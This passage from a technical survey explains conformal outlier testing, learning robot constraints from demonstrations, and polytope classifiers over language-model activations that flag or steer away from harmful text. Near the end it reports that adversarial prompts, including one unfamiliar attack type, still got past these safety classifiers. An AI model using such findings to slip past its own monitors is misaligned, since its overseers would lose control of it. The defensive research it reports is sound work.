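An average can also hide large differences between kinds of behavior. If 90% of acceptable driving is in cities and 10% on motorways, a rule that rejects none of the city driving and half of the motorway driving has an overall false-rejection rate of 5%. Calibrating separately on each kind of road fixes this, provided that each has at least 19 examples. When the context varies continuously, an exact guarantee would have to hold at every value. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe this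 as impossible without assumptions about the distribution, and look for weaker guarantees that are achievable. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), any method with exact validity for continuous features and all distributions must produce a trivial prediction set.

A similar argument applies to acceptable behavior. Suppose that, whatever Q is, a rule accepts each acceptable behavior with probability at least 95% over the calibration set. Now suppose a violation z were instead acceptable and occurred once in a billion draws, with Q otherwise unchanged. The rule would have to accept z at least 95% of the time. But a sample of 1,000 examples would almost never contain z, so it would look just like a sample from the original Q. The rule must therefore accept z at least about 95% of the time even when z is a violation. Since z could be any violation,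 the rule accepts every violation this often, which makes it nearly useless.

### Checking many behaviors at once

Suppose a system checks 1,000 actions, of which 10 are violations. A rule with a 5% false-rejection rate flags about 50 acceptable actions. Even if it catches all 10 violations, about five in six of its alarms are false. When people have to investigate each alarm, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged actions that are acceptable, is more useful than the false-rejection rate.

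The standard way to control this rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the points with the k smallest p-values. The usual proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, the p-values of all the new points are too small.

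Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence makes some tests fail. Fisher's method combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any violations. With a nominal error rate of 5% and three times as many test points as calibration examples, its true error rate approaches 20.5% in large samples. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works because the p-values of acceptable points have a form of positive dependence that preserves its guarantee, which is that the false discovery rate is at most α times the acceptable share of the batch.

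That is again an average, so the share of false alarms in a particular batch can be much higher. The guarantee also fails if someone sees too few alarms at α = 0.05 and then switches to 0.10. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) solves both problems with an upper bound on the actual share of false alarms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every cut-off simultaneously.

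Their method relies on the ranks of acceptable points among the calibration examples having the same joint distribution whatever Q and the score are, so a computer can simulate the ranks with uniform random numbers. From many simulations it constructs a curve G(t) such that, with the required probability, the share of m acceptable points with p-values of t or less is at most G(t) for every t. Suppose m = 1,000 and G(0.01) = 0.02. If the bound holds and the system flags 50 points at a cut-off of 0.01, at most 20 of them, or 40%, are false alarms. Because the bound covers every t, the user can look at the whole curve before choosing a cut-off.

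### Valid tests that find nothing

Controlling the false discovery rate does not ensure that a system catches any violations, because a system that flags nothing has a rate of zero. Hennhöfer and Preisach show that a small calibration set can make detection almost impossible even with a perfect score. With 1,000 calibration examples, a batch of 1,000 points and α = 0.10, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1001 and the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off for k points is k/10,000. The procedure therefore has to flag at least ten points or none.

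If the batch contains ten violations and all of them score above every acceptable point, the procedure catches them all. If it contains only five, they cannot reach the cut-off without help from acceptable points that happen to have very small p-values. On average, the procedure then catches 3.1% of the violations, and no improvement in the score can raise that figure. In general, m₁ perfectly separated violations are sure to be caught only when

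n + 1 ≥ m/(αm₁).

If this batch contains a single violation, detecting it requires 9,999 calibration examples. Rare violations are therefore hard for conformal methods to detect, even when they look nothing like acceptable behavior.

A large calibration set does not guarantee detection either. Detection depends on how many violations score higher than nearly all acceptable points, so two scores with the same AUC can differ in power by tens of percentage points. A user can check the inequality for an assumed number of violations, but estimating power requires representative violations.

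### Using known violations without losing validity

Known violations can make a conformal test more powerful without affecting its limit on false rejections. The simplest method is to train a classifier on them and some of the acceptable examples, then use its output as the score. The calibration set contains only acceptable examples, so the earlier proof still applies, however biased the violations are.

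Liang and colleagues found that this often works poorly when acceptable examples greatly outnumber the violations. Their alternative computes two preliminary p-values for each point. The first, u₀, is small when the point looks unlike the acceptable examples, and the second, u₁, is small when it looks unlike the known violations. The ratio u₀/u₁ is therefore smallest for points that resemble known violations and don't resemble acceptable examples. The method then ranks this ratio among the ratios of the calibration examples, because the ratio is not a valid p-value. The final rank satisfies the usual guarantee.

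The ratio can help or harm. Suppose, for example, that 90% of acceptable behavior has u₁ = 0.05 and the other 10%, which looks somewhat like the known violations, has u₁ = 0.5. In both groups, u₀ is uniform between 0 and 1. Two violations each have u₀ = 0.04, so a test that ignored the known violations would reject both at the 5% level.

- One is of the known kind, with u₁ = 0.8. Its ratio is 0.05, and only about 0.5% of acceptable behavior has a ratio that low. Its final p-value falls from 0.04 to about 0.005.
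- The other is of a new kind, with u₁ = 0.05. Its ratio is 0.8, and 7.6% of acceptable behavior has a ratio that low. Its final p-value rises to 0.076, so the rule accepts it.

Acceptable behavior that resembles known violations causes the harm, because it moves ahead of the new violation in the ranking. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks.

In tests on photographs, Liang and colleagues treated hamsters and guinea pigs as acceptable and eight other animals as violations. Their method often came close to the better of two ideal benchmarks, one using the best one-class model in hindsight and the other using the best two-class classifier in hindsight. But they split the violations randomly between training and test, so the known violations were representative.

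Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, simulated unrepresentative violations, using 200 features and 60, 600 or 6,000 known violations. Half of the known violations matched one kind of violation in the test data, and the researchers gradually moved the other half away from the second kind. As they did, the method of Liang and colleagues lost power until it did worse than a conformal test that ignored the known violations. A learner whose known violations all come from one side might lose more power, since half of those in this simulation always matched a kind in the test data.

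The same simulation suggests that the problem lies partly in how a method uses the labels. Sun and colleagues' method gives more weight to test points from times or places where violations seem common. It had the highest power in most cases when combined with a classifier trained on the same biased violations. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because Liang and colleagues' method did not use time or place.

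### Learning from the batch being tested

The points to be tested may themselves contain information about W. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, present a method called AdaDetect that uses this information without needing any known violations:

1. Split the acceptable examples into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Mix the calibration part with the unlabelled test points.
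3. Train a classifier to distinguish the training part from the mixture, and use the estimated probability of belonging to the mixture as the score.
4. Compute p-values from the calibration part and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

This is valid despite the rule that the score must not depend on the points it is applied to, because the classifier treats every point in the mixture alike, whether it is a calibration example or a test point. Swapping a calibration example with an acceptable test point therefore leaves the score function unchanged, so their scores remain exchangeable. Violations occur only in the mixture, so a good classifier gives them higher scores. The ideal score ranks points by the ratio of the violation density to the acceptable density, as in semi-supervised novelty detection.

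Marandon and colleagues tested the method on batches of 1,000 points containing 100 violations, with 5,000 acceptable examples and a target false discovery rate of 10%. The table gives the average share of violations each method found.

| Data set | Conformal test with a one-class isolation forest | AdaDetect with a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% |
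| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% |
| MNIST digits | 0% | 3% |

Both methods kept the false discovery rate within the target on every data set. The choice of classifier mattered a great deal. AdaDetect found 93% of the violations among the digits when it used a convolutional network, which suits images. A one-class method using the same kind of network found only 3%, so most of AdaDetect's gain came from the unlabelled batch.

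AdaDetect does not use known violations, so unrepresentative ones cannot mislead it. But these experiments favored it, since 10% of each test batch were violations. Marandon and colleagues warn that a simple one-class score can do better when violations are very sparse. Like PU methods, AdaDetect also learns nothing about violations absent from its unlabelled data.

### When acceptable behavior changes

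All these guarantees require the calibration examples to be exchangeable with acceptable behavior in use. Unnoticed violations in the calibration set can break this assumption. Suppose 5 of 99 calibration examples are copies of one violation with a very high score. A new copy ties with all five, so its p-value is 0.06 and a rule with α = 0.05 accepts it. Acceptable behavior scores lower, so the rule accepts it too and the false-rejection rate is zero. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination often makes tests reject too rarely, though in theory it can also make them reject too often.

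If acceptable behavior changes over time, the false-rejection rate can rise or fall. Suppose acceptable behavior followed N(0, 1) during calibration, and the rule rejects values above 1.645. The rule rejects 26% of acceptable behavior if the mean later rises to 1, and 0.4% if it falls to −1. Tests on held-out examples from before the change would show 5% in both cases. But if no acceptable behavior becomes more than c times as common as before, the average false-rejection rate is at most cα.

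Learning from the test batch can make this problem worse. Suppose the mean rises to 1 and the batch contains no violations. AdaDetect's classifier would learn to separate the old acceptable examples from the new ones by giving high values more anomalous scores. About 26% of the new points would then have p-values of 0.05 or less, compared with 17% for a fixed score based on distance from zero. Marandon and colleagues acknowledge that their p-values can be invalid even on average when acceptable behavior differs between the two samples.

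If the change in the distribution of acceptable behavior is known, weighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee. Each example's weight is its density under the current distribution divided by its density under the calibration distribution, and the p-value adds up weights instead of counting examples. Suppose the calibration set contains 89 city and 10 motorway drives, from a population with 90% city driving, and acceptable driving is now half city and half motorway. Each city drive then has a weight of 0.56 and each motorway drive a weight of 5. Because a new motorway drive also has a weight of 5, its smallest possible p-value rises from 0.01 to about 0.048. The test is valid again, but at the 5% level it can reject a motorway drive only if that drive is more unusual than every calibration example.

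Hennhöfer and Preisach add that weighted p-values may lack the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs, so controlling the false discovery rate requires a different procedure. In practice the weights are also estimated, and errors in them weaken the guarantee. Weighting cannot account for acceptable behavior that is missing from the calibration data.

The remaining option is to recalibrate on recent examples, which requires someone to judge which of them are acceptable. Recalibrating on whatever the system accepted would gradually shrink the accepted region. If each round rejects the most suspicious 5% of what the previous round accepted, the tenth rule rejects 40% of acceptable behavior, even if that behavior never changes. Using all recent behavior avoids the shrinkage but puts unnoticed violations into the calibration set.

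## Learning constraints from demonstrated behavior

Robots and vehicles usually act for a known purpose, which gives a learner evidence that the methods described so far have not used. If a driver takes a long detour when a shorter route was available, something was probably wrong with the shorter route. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, reason this way to learn constraints without waiting for violations.

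### Violations inferred from what an expert declined

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) starts from an expert's safe demonstrations. Each is a trajectory, a sequence of states and control actions. The learner is also given the start and goal of each task, the cost the expert was minimizing (such as path length) and the dynamics, which determine how the robot responds to its controls. The demonstrations must be nearly optimal, with a cost at most 1 + δ times the lowest cost of any safe trajectory for the same task.

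If δ = 0, any trajectory that reaches the same goal at a lower cost and obeys the known limits must break the unknown constraint, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. A sampling algorithm generates such trajectories on a computer, so no robot has to carry them out. When the expert is less reliable, fewer trajectories count as violations. If a demonstration has a cost of 11 and δ is 0.1, an alternative with a cost of 10.5 might be safe, and only those with a cost below 10 are certain violations.

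A violating trajectory doesn't show which of its states is forbidden. Chou and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells and look for a value O(z) for each cell z, with 1 for forbidden and 0 for allowed. The values have to satisfy two conditions:

- The sum of O(z) over the cells of each demonstration is 0.
- The sum of O(z) over the cells of each inferred violation is at least 1.

This is an integer program, and it usually has many solutions. If a shortcut crosses two cells that no demonstration visits, the first, the second or both may be forbidden. To find which cells are certainly forbidden, the method sets one cell at a time to "allowed" and checks whether any solution remains. If none does, that cell must be forbidden.

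In a small test, the forbidden set was a U-shape in a grid of 25 cells, which has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible forbidden sets. The next table shows how many of them remained consistent with the data.

| Demonstrations | Using safe paths only | Adding inferred violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in only two cells. Every available shortcut through one of these cells also crosses the other, so no demonstration could show which of the two is forbidden.

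### Evidence only where there was something to gain

Inferred violations have their own bias. Let A be the unit disc again, and suppose an expert must choose one point (x, y), with a known reward of x. The expert picks (1, 0), the acceptable point with the highest reward. Every point with x > 1 would have earned more, so the learner can mark that half-plane as violations. The resulting boundary touches the disc, which is better than the line at x = 1.5 that a classifier drew from known violations near (2, 0). But the estimated region is still unbounded on the left, because the expert had no reward to gain by going there.

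The same reasoning applies to several tasks. If task k has reward rₖ·x and the expert chooses xₖ, the points that remain possible are those with

rₖ·x ≤ rₖ·xₖ for every k.

This is the polytope P from the discussion of linear constraints, with the rewards as its normals, so bounding it requires at least d + 1 tasks whose rewards positively span the space. If the rewards all depend on the same few features, the region remains unbounded along the other features, however many experts the learner watches. For example, watching drivers who always want to arrive sooner can help the learner estimate the maximum speed allowed on a motorway, but not the minimum.

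Chou and colleagues prove a further limit for trajectories. To be certain that a particular state is forbidden, the learner needs a violating trajectory whose other states are all known to be safe. The states just before and after the forbidden one are then safe and at most one step away, so the learner can only be certain about forbidden states within one step of the boundary. If a robot moves at most half a metre per step and the obstacle is a square 10 metres wide, these states form an outer ring covering 19% of the obstacle. In continuous time, the ring shrinks to the boundary itself.

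Missing the interior may do little harm, since the same robot cannot get there without first landing in the ring. However, the learner may not recover the whole ring either. When the cost is path length, a straight path has no shorter alternative, so it reveals no forbidden states. A shortcut near the middle of a long straight edge crosses several forbidden states, so the learner cannot tell which of them are forbidden. The cells that the method could prove forbidden were usually a small part of the obstacle. Chou and colleagues filled in the rest by preferring smooth shapes, which often worked well but is not guaranteed to.

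Even ideal demonstrations may not identify the forbidden set. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that methods that infer constraints from demonstrations learn the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which includes more than the failures. An expert who avoids every crash also avoids every state that leads unavoidably to one, so the demonstrations are the same whichever set the expert is trying to avoid.

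On a single-track road blocked by a fallen tree, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so no safe demonstration shows it travelling at that speed 30 metres from the tree. The learned rule is right for this car, too strict for one that brakes at 8 m/s² and stops within 25 metres, and dangerous for a lorry that brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 67 metres. The acceptable set therefore depends on who is acting, and a constraint learned from one machine may not be safe for another. The proof also assumes an idealized expert who takes every survivable action with some probability, but real demonstrations cover far fewer actions.

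### What safe demonstrations guarantee on their own

All these inferences require a known objective and a nearly optimal expert. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) guarantees safety without either requirement. Its demonstrators obey the same constraints but may have different goals, like drivers with different destinations.

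The method describes each policy π, a rule for choosing actions, by a vector f(π). This holds the policy's d features added up over time, with later steps counting for less, and averaged over chance. A policy is safe if

φⱼ·f(π) ≤ ξⱼ for every constraint j,

where the learner knows neither the weights φⱼ nor the limits ξⱼ. If π₁ and π₂ are safe and a third policy has features λf(π₁) + (1 − λ)f(π₂), with λ between 0 and 1, then its cost under constraint j is at most λξⱼ + (1 − λ)ξⱼ = ξⱼ. The set of safe policies is therefore convex in these features, and any policy whose features lie in the convex hull of the demonstrations' features is safe. This is the safety theorem, and it holds even if the demonstrators are poor at their tasks.

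As with convex sets in general, the hull is also the largest set of policies that the demonstrations alone can guarantee to be acceptable. Any policy outside it could violate an unknown constraint that is consistent with the demonstrations.

Convexity is plausible here because the constraints apply to averages. Passing a tree on the left and passing it on the right are both safe, and a driver who does each half the time is safe too. But the average position is inside the tree, so if position were the only feature, the method might also accept a policy that drives into it. In the researchers' driving simulation, the features include indicators for crashing and for leaving the road. These are zero in every safe demonstration, so they are zero for every policy in the hull. Because the features already identify the worst violations, the method mainly has to learn limits on things like speed.

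The guarantee comes with false rejection of acceptable behavior. A hull of k points has at most k − 1 dimensions, so with d or fewer demonstrations it is flat and has no interior. Suppose one driver averages 80 km/h at a distance of 40 metres from the car ahead, and another averages 100 km/h at 60 metres. Their hull is the line segment between those two points, which excludes a driver who averages 80 km/h at 60 metres, even though that driver is at least as cautious as both in speed and distance. Lindner and colleagues compute flat hulls within the subspace that the demonstrations span. This solves the numerical problem, but the hull is still flat.

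The hull grows to cover the safe set faster with demonstrations than with random points in a ball, because an expert with a linear reward chooses a corner of the safe set. If future rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards, the hull eventually contains the best safe policy for nearly all of them. The paper's bound depends on the number of corners. For a 95% chance that no safe policy outside the hull is better, it requires about 350 demonstrations for a square and about 200,000 for a ten-dimensional box. The guarantee doesn't cover new tasks that reward something the demonstrators never wanted, though the policies in the hull are still safe for those tasks.

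The averages f(π) must also be accurate. With ten features, three constraints, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, costs range from 0 to 10. Keeping every cost within 0.1 of its limit with 95% confidence then requires about 47,000 recorded trajectories per demonstrator, according to the paper's formula.

In simulations on 10 × 10 grids, the method always returned safe policies, including when the goals or the dynamics changed. Methods that inferred a reward to explain the demonstrations often broke the constraints. In the driving simulation, the method learned from left and right turns at a crossroads and then drove straight on safely, but it needed around 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the hull was small, the planner sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car stood still before the crossroads.

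### The gap between the two bounds

Demonstrations give an inner bound on A, and inferred violations give an outer bound. If A is convex, it contains the convex hull of the experts' choices, and if the experts are optimal, it lies inside the polytope that their rewards define. For example, if A is the unit disc, four experts rewarded for going as far as possible right, left, up and down choose (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The hull has an area of 2 and the polytope an area of 4, compared with about 3.14 for the disc.

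In ten dimensions, with 20 experts, one pulling in each direction along each axis, the gap is far wider. The hull has a volume of 0.00028, the ball 2.55, and the polytope 1,024. Almost all of the behavior in the polytope could therefore be either acceptable or a violation.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) find that the region safe under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations can be tiny or disconnected, which can leave a robot with no path to its goal that is guaranteed to be safe. Their method keeps a probability distribution over these constraints, plans a path with a chosen probability of safety, and updates the distribution with what the robot senses on the way.

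This makes planning possible, but the probabilities depend partly on the prior distribution. If demonstrations show only that the far side of an obstacle is between 2 and 10 metres away, a path at 9 metres has an 87.5% chance of clearing it under a uniform prior. A prior that favoured large obstacles would give a lower probability, and the demonstrations would be equally consistent with either prior.

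### The learner's own trajectories as unlabelled data

Another way to fill the gap is to let the learner try things in a simulator. Its own trajectories contain a mixture of acceptable states and violations, so they can serve as unlabelled data. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, build a method called PUCL on this idea. The learner knows the reward and trains a policy to maximize it under the constraint learned so far. It keeps the trajectories that earn more than the demonstration from the same starting point, allowing for some imperfection in the expert, and then updates the constraint in two steps:

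1. For each state in these trajectories, measure the average distance to the nearest few demonstrated states. If it exceeds a threshold, count the state as a reliable violation.
2. Train a neural network to separate the demonstrated states from the reliable violations, including those found in earlier rounds.

The new constraint blocks the policy's old shortcut, so the next round of training searches for another. The violations therefore come from the learner's own behavior, as they did when language models trained on their own wrong answers. Unlike methods based on the PU risk, PUCL does not need the labelled and unlabelled acceptable states to have the same distribution.

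Peng and Billard's method depends heavily on the distance threshold. A threshold of zero forbids nearly everything the expert did not do, and a high one misses violations close to the demonstrations. Peng and Billard acknowledge that choosing the threshold can be tricky. For a simulated two-legged robot with 18 features, they set it by guessing that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were violations, which amounts to guessing the class prior.

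In one test, a robot arm had to reach a target without entering the space around some tall cylinders. From ten demonstrations, it learned a region to avoid that covered 94.2% of the truly forbidden space. The region was about twice as large as that space, and only 47.6% of it was truly forbidden. The resulting policy broke the true constraint in 0.47% of its steps.

In a test with an unknown speed limit and 30 demonstrations, PUCL's policy broke the limit in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for an earlier method that treats every state its policy visits as a violation. When its policy visits the same acceptable states as the expert, the earlier method penalizes those states and can end up forbidding them.

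*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), by the same researchers, uses ordinary PU learning. It assumes that the expert and the policy visit acceptable states in similar proportions, which the PUCL paper calls potentially unrealistic. The 2024 paper also explains why earlier violations must stay in the training data. Once a policy stops going left around an obstacle, new trajectories contain no evidence about the left side, and the network may start to allow that route again.

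### Predicting violations without a simulator

PUCL's policy has to break the constraint before the learner can correct it, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this problem by learning a model of the dynamics from the safe demonstrations alone. The method makes small random changes to the expert's actions, uses the model to predict the outcomes, and keeps the variations that would have earned more reward. The comparison includes an estimate of later rewards, so a variation that gains a little now but loses more afterwards doesn't qualify.

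If the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, every variation that earns more reward must contain a violation. Zhang and colleagues do not expect either condition to hold perfectly, so they use the result as a guide for training. They also use the expert's optimality to infer the boundary's direction. Where a constraint holds an optimal expert back, the reward rises fastest in the direction the constraint forbids. For the expert at (1, 0) on the disc, both directions point right. One demonstration can therefore supply a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction there.

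In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707 of the area covered by either, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, a leading method that also trains on recordings that may contain violations. On five simulated robots, mean violations fell by between 35% and 97% relative to ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps in every 1,000.

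These are large improvements, but a robot that breaks its constraint 15 times in 1,000 steps is still far from safe. The method also needs a known reward, and its evidence about violations has to come from behavior away from the demonstrations, where its model is least reliable. It keeps only variations that yield more reward, so it has the same bias as the 2018 method.

Estimating a constraint is much easier when its form is known. Zhang and colleagues used a single demonstration to estimate how far back a running robot could go, which was the only unknown. They estimated the limit as −2.98, and the true value was −3. The same approach gave −2.05 for another robot with the same limit, whose demonstration was further from optimal.

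### Learning from recorded failures

Other methods do not assume a known reward and learn from recordings of bad behavior. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns from whole trajectories that people have marked as undesirable, without labels for individual steps. It uses multiple-instance learning, which infers labels for single items from labels on groups. The difficulty resembles the one in the integer program, where a bad trajectory shows only that something in it was forbidden. *OSIL* (2026) learns a cost that estimates how likely behavior is to be undesirable. Both papers report safer policies with no loss of reward.

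However, such recordings are known violations and have the same weaknesses as other biased negatives. Neither method can rely on a known reward to find failures that nobody has recorded.

Methods in the wider field, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, are still generally limited by their dependence on a known reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that these methods need someone to separate the task from the safety requirement in advance. Lindner and colleagues do not need to know the reward, but their accepted set is much smaller as a result. Some recent work also trades safety against reward. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) explicitly balances caution against high-reward trajectories with potentially unsafe steps.

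### Choosing what to ask

Much of the evidence is missing because nobody set a task that would reveal it, so a learner that can choose the tasks can look for it. After watching an expert who gains by moving right across the disc, it can ask for a demonstration from one who gains by moving left. Three well-chosen tasks enclose the disc in a triangle, and every demonstration is still safe.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate the choice of tasks. They represent the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and draw several possible constraints from it. The algorithm finds the point on each sampled constraint's boundary where the distribution is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should pass close to that point. The expert's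 demonstration shows where the true boundary is, and the process repeats.

They compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. For a simulated quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the learned constraint classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points correctly, against 94.2% with random tasks, so it made about a seventh as many errors. In three tests with a wheeled vehicle, accuracy was between 99.6% and 100%, against 94.9% to 99.1% with random tasks. Most of the difference was near the edges of obstacles.

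A person can help more simply by watching the robot and stopping it when it becomes unsafe. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this method, which needs neither a known reward nor an optimal expert. The labels come from places the robot actually goes. However, the person has to recognize the danger, and each label requires a trajectory to go wrong.

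Asking for demonstrations avoids that problem, but the method of Qiu and colleagues requires known dynamics, a known cost function and an expert who can start wherever the algorithm chooses. Asking may also not be enough when there are many dimensions, since Goyal and Rademacher's exponential lower bound holds even for a learner that can ask about any point. The obstacles in the quadcopter and vehicle tests occupied two or three dimensions. For a robot arm with seven joints, Qiu and colleagues again report better results than with random tasks, but give no accuracy figure because sampling the seven-dimensional space was too difficult.

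## Acceptable regions for language models

The obstacles in the quadcopter and vehicle tests had two or three dimensions. A language model represents each piece of text as a vector of thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which of those numbers separate acceptable text from harmful text. Researchers learn the boundary from labelled violations, acceptable text, or both.

### Walls learned from labelled violations

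Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, start from the convex-hull method of Lindner and colleagues. Computing a hull is impractical in thousands of dimensions, so they train a classifier, the Safety Polytope, instead. It reads the activations that one layer of the model produces for a token. An encoder made of a linear map and ReLU units turns these into 16,384 features f, none of which can be negative. The classifier accepts the text if

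φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K.

Each inequality is a flat wall. Training adjusts the encoder, the normals φₖ and the offsets ξₖ to minimize a sum of penalties:

- Each safe example adds max(0, κ + φₖ·f − ξₖ) for every wall k. This is zero only if the example is inside the wall by a margin κ.
- Each unsafe example adds max(0, κ − φₖ·f + ξₖ) for a single wall k. This is zero only if the example is beyond that wall by the same margin.
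- Two further terms penalize large features and large weights φₖ.

The algorithm first assigns each unsafe example to the wall it violates most. It then moves some examples to other walls that they also violate, so that the examples aren't all assigned to one wall.

Under Lindner and colleagues' assumptions, the hull is guaranteed to lie inside the acceptable set. Replacing the hull with a classifier loses this guarantee, because the polytope only has to exclude the violations in its training data. It accepts everything its walls don't exclude, much as in Cheng's argument about prohibitions.

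The training objective does not force the polytope to be bounded. In the disc example, one wall facing (2, 0) would exclude every known violation. Any other wall could shrink to φₖ = 0 with ξₖ = κ, where it excludes no points and adds nothing to the loss. Chen and colleagues found that many walls did stay inactive during training.

The encoder makes a bounded region easier to obtain because its features cannot be negative. By the positive-spanning condition, one more wall with a positive weight on every feature would close the region. For two features, f₁ + f₂ ≤ 10 encloses a triangle. But training gives a feature a positive weight only if some unsafe example activates it. Otherwise, its weights end up at zero or below, and the region is unbounded along that feature. Real activations have limited size, so the useful measure is how much of the reachable space the walls leave open, as with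 the box around the disc.

Chen and colleagues tested the classifier on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled safe or unsafe in 14 categories of harm. For the model Ministral-8B, accuracy rose from 76.8% with one wall to 82.5% with 40. Some walls specialized, although training did not use the category labels. One responded mainly to words about kidnapping and another to words about bullying.

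The polytope can also steer a model. When the activations fall outside it, an algorithm looks for a small change that moves them back inside before the model writes the next token. On three models, steering made adversarial prompts much less successful, including most types absent from training. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, changed by at most 0.1 points. One unfamiliar type of attack still succeeded every time against the smallest model. Success against unfamiliar attacks is also weaker evidence than success against unfamiliar violations would be, because different attacks can lead a model to produce the same harmful text.

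An open region can still cause many false rejections. When the researchers used the polytope to refuse instead of steer, Ministral's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The safe training examples were responses to attack prompts, which may explain why the polytope rejected so many answers to exam questions.

### What a fit with two planes means

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category. It replaces the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a few active features. On a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, the best number of walls ranged from 5 to 25 when the walls started in random directions. With the autoencoder, two walls were best for 10 of the 14 categories. On the larger Qwen3.5-9B,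 two were best for 12 categories, and accuracy ranged from 94.9% to 99.0% across the 13 categories with results. A single polytope for all the categories used 36 walls and reached 94.0% accuracy.

One interpretation of the result is that categories of harm are simple. Uehara and colleagues consider it suggestive evidence for this, in line with the hypothesis that language models represent concepts as directions in their activations. If the categories are simple, a modest number of violations might be enough to locate the boundaries for a whole category.

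The other interpretation is that the training violations are narrow. The method groups the unsafe training examples into clusters and starts with one wall facing each cluster's centre, so the number of walls depends on how the known violations are grouped. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which measures how well separated they are. This score is undefined for a single cluster, so the method must choose at least two. In the disc example, it would place two walls on the right and leave the left side open.

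The starting walls also miss some violations. Each cluster centre is an average of non-negative features, so a wall has a positive weight only on features that some violation in its cluster activates. A violation that activates none of the features weighted by either wall scores zero on both and passes, however strongly it activates other features. Later training can change the weights, but the training data include no violations of this kind.

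Accuracy on BeaverTails cannot settle the question because the training and test examples come from the same collection. Uehara and colleagues leave tests on new kinds of harm to future work. Their other results somewhat support the narrow reading. On a moderation benchmark of 482 prompts, adding the polytope to Qwen2-1.5B raised the share of harmful requests blocked only slightly, from 82.4% to 84.1%, and lowered the share of helpful requests allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

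They also tried replacing each wall with a cone around the known violations and accepting everything outside the cones. A cone with a half-angle below 90 degrees rejects less space than a flat wall through its tip and perpendicular to its axis. Yet the cones raised accuracy across all the categories from 94.0% to 95.6%. Part of this gain may come from a difference in how the two methods scale their weights, but it shows that a rule can do better on such a test while rejecting less of the unexplored space. The evidence therefore supports two planes as a description of the recorded violations much more strongly than as a description of everything else in each category.

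### Learning from acceptable text alone

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use no harmful examples in training. Their method, T3, flags text that differs from a collection of safe reference texts. Three existing encoders each turn a text into a vector of length 1. For each encoder, T3 computes four features of a new text, using m reference texts and the batch of n texts being tested:

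- Precision is 1 if the new text lies in the ball around at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise. Each ball extends to that reference text's kth nearest neighbour among the others.
- Density is the number of these balls that contain the new text, divided by km.
- Recall is the share of reference texts inside the new text's own ball, which extends to its kth nearest neighbour in the batch.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains any reference text, and 0 otherwise.

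The balls in the first feature form a region like Devroye and Wise's estimate of the support, except that they are larger where examples are sparse. T3 then fits a one-class SVM or a mixture of Gaussians to the 12 features of safe texts and treats a new text as suspicious if its features are unusual. A text far from every reference text has zero precision and density in any direction, so T3 does not need a violation from each direction to detect unfamiliar text.

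The researchers tested T3 on 18 benchmarks. The next table gives the false-rejection rates of the one-class SVM version of T3 and the best competing method on each benchmark, with the threshold set to catch 95% of violations.

| Violations | T3 | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations involving code (PolyGuard) | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| Offensive posts (OffensEval) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
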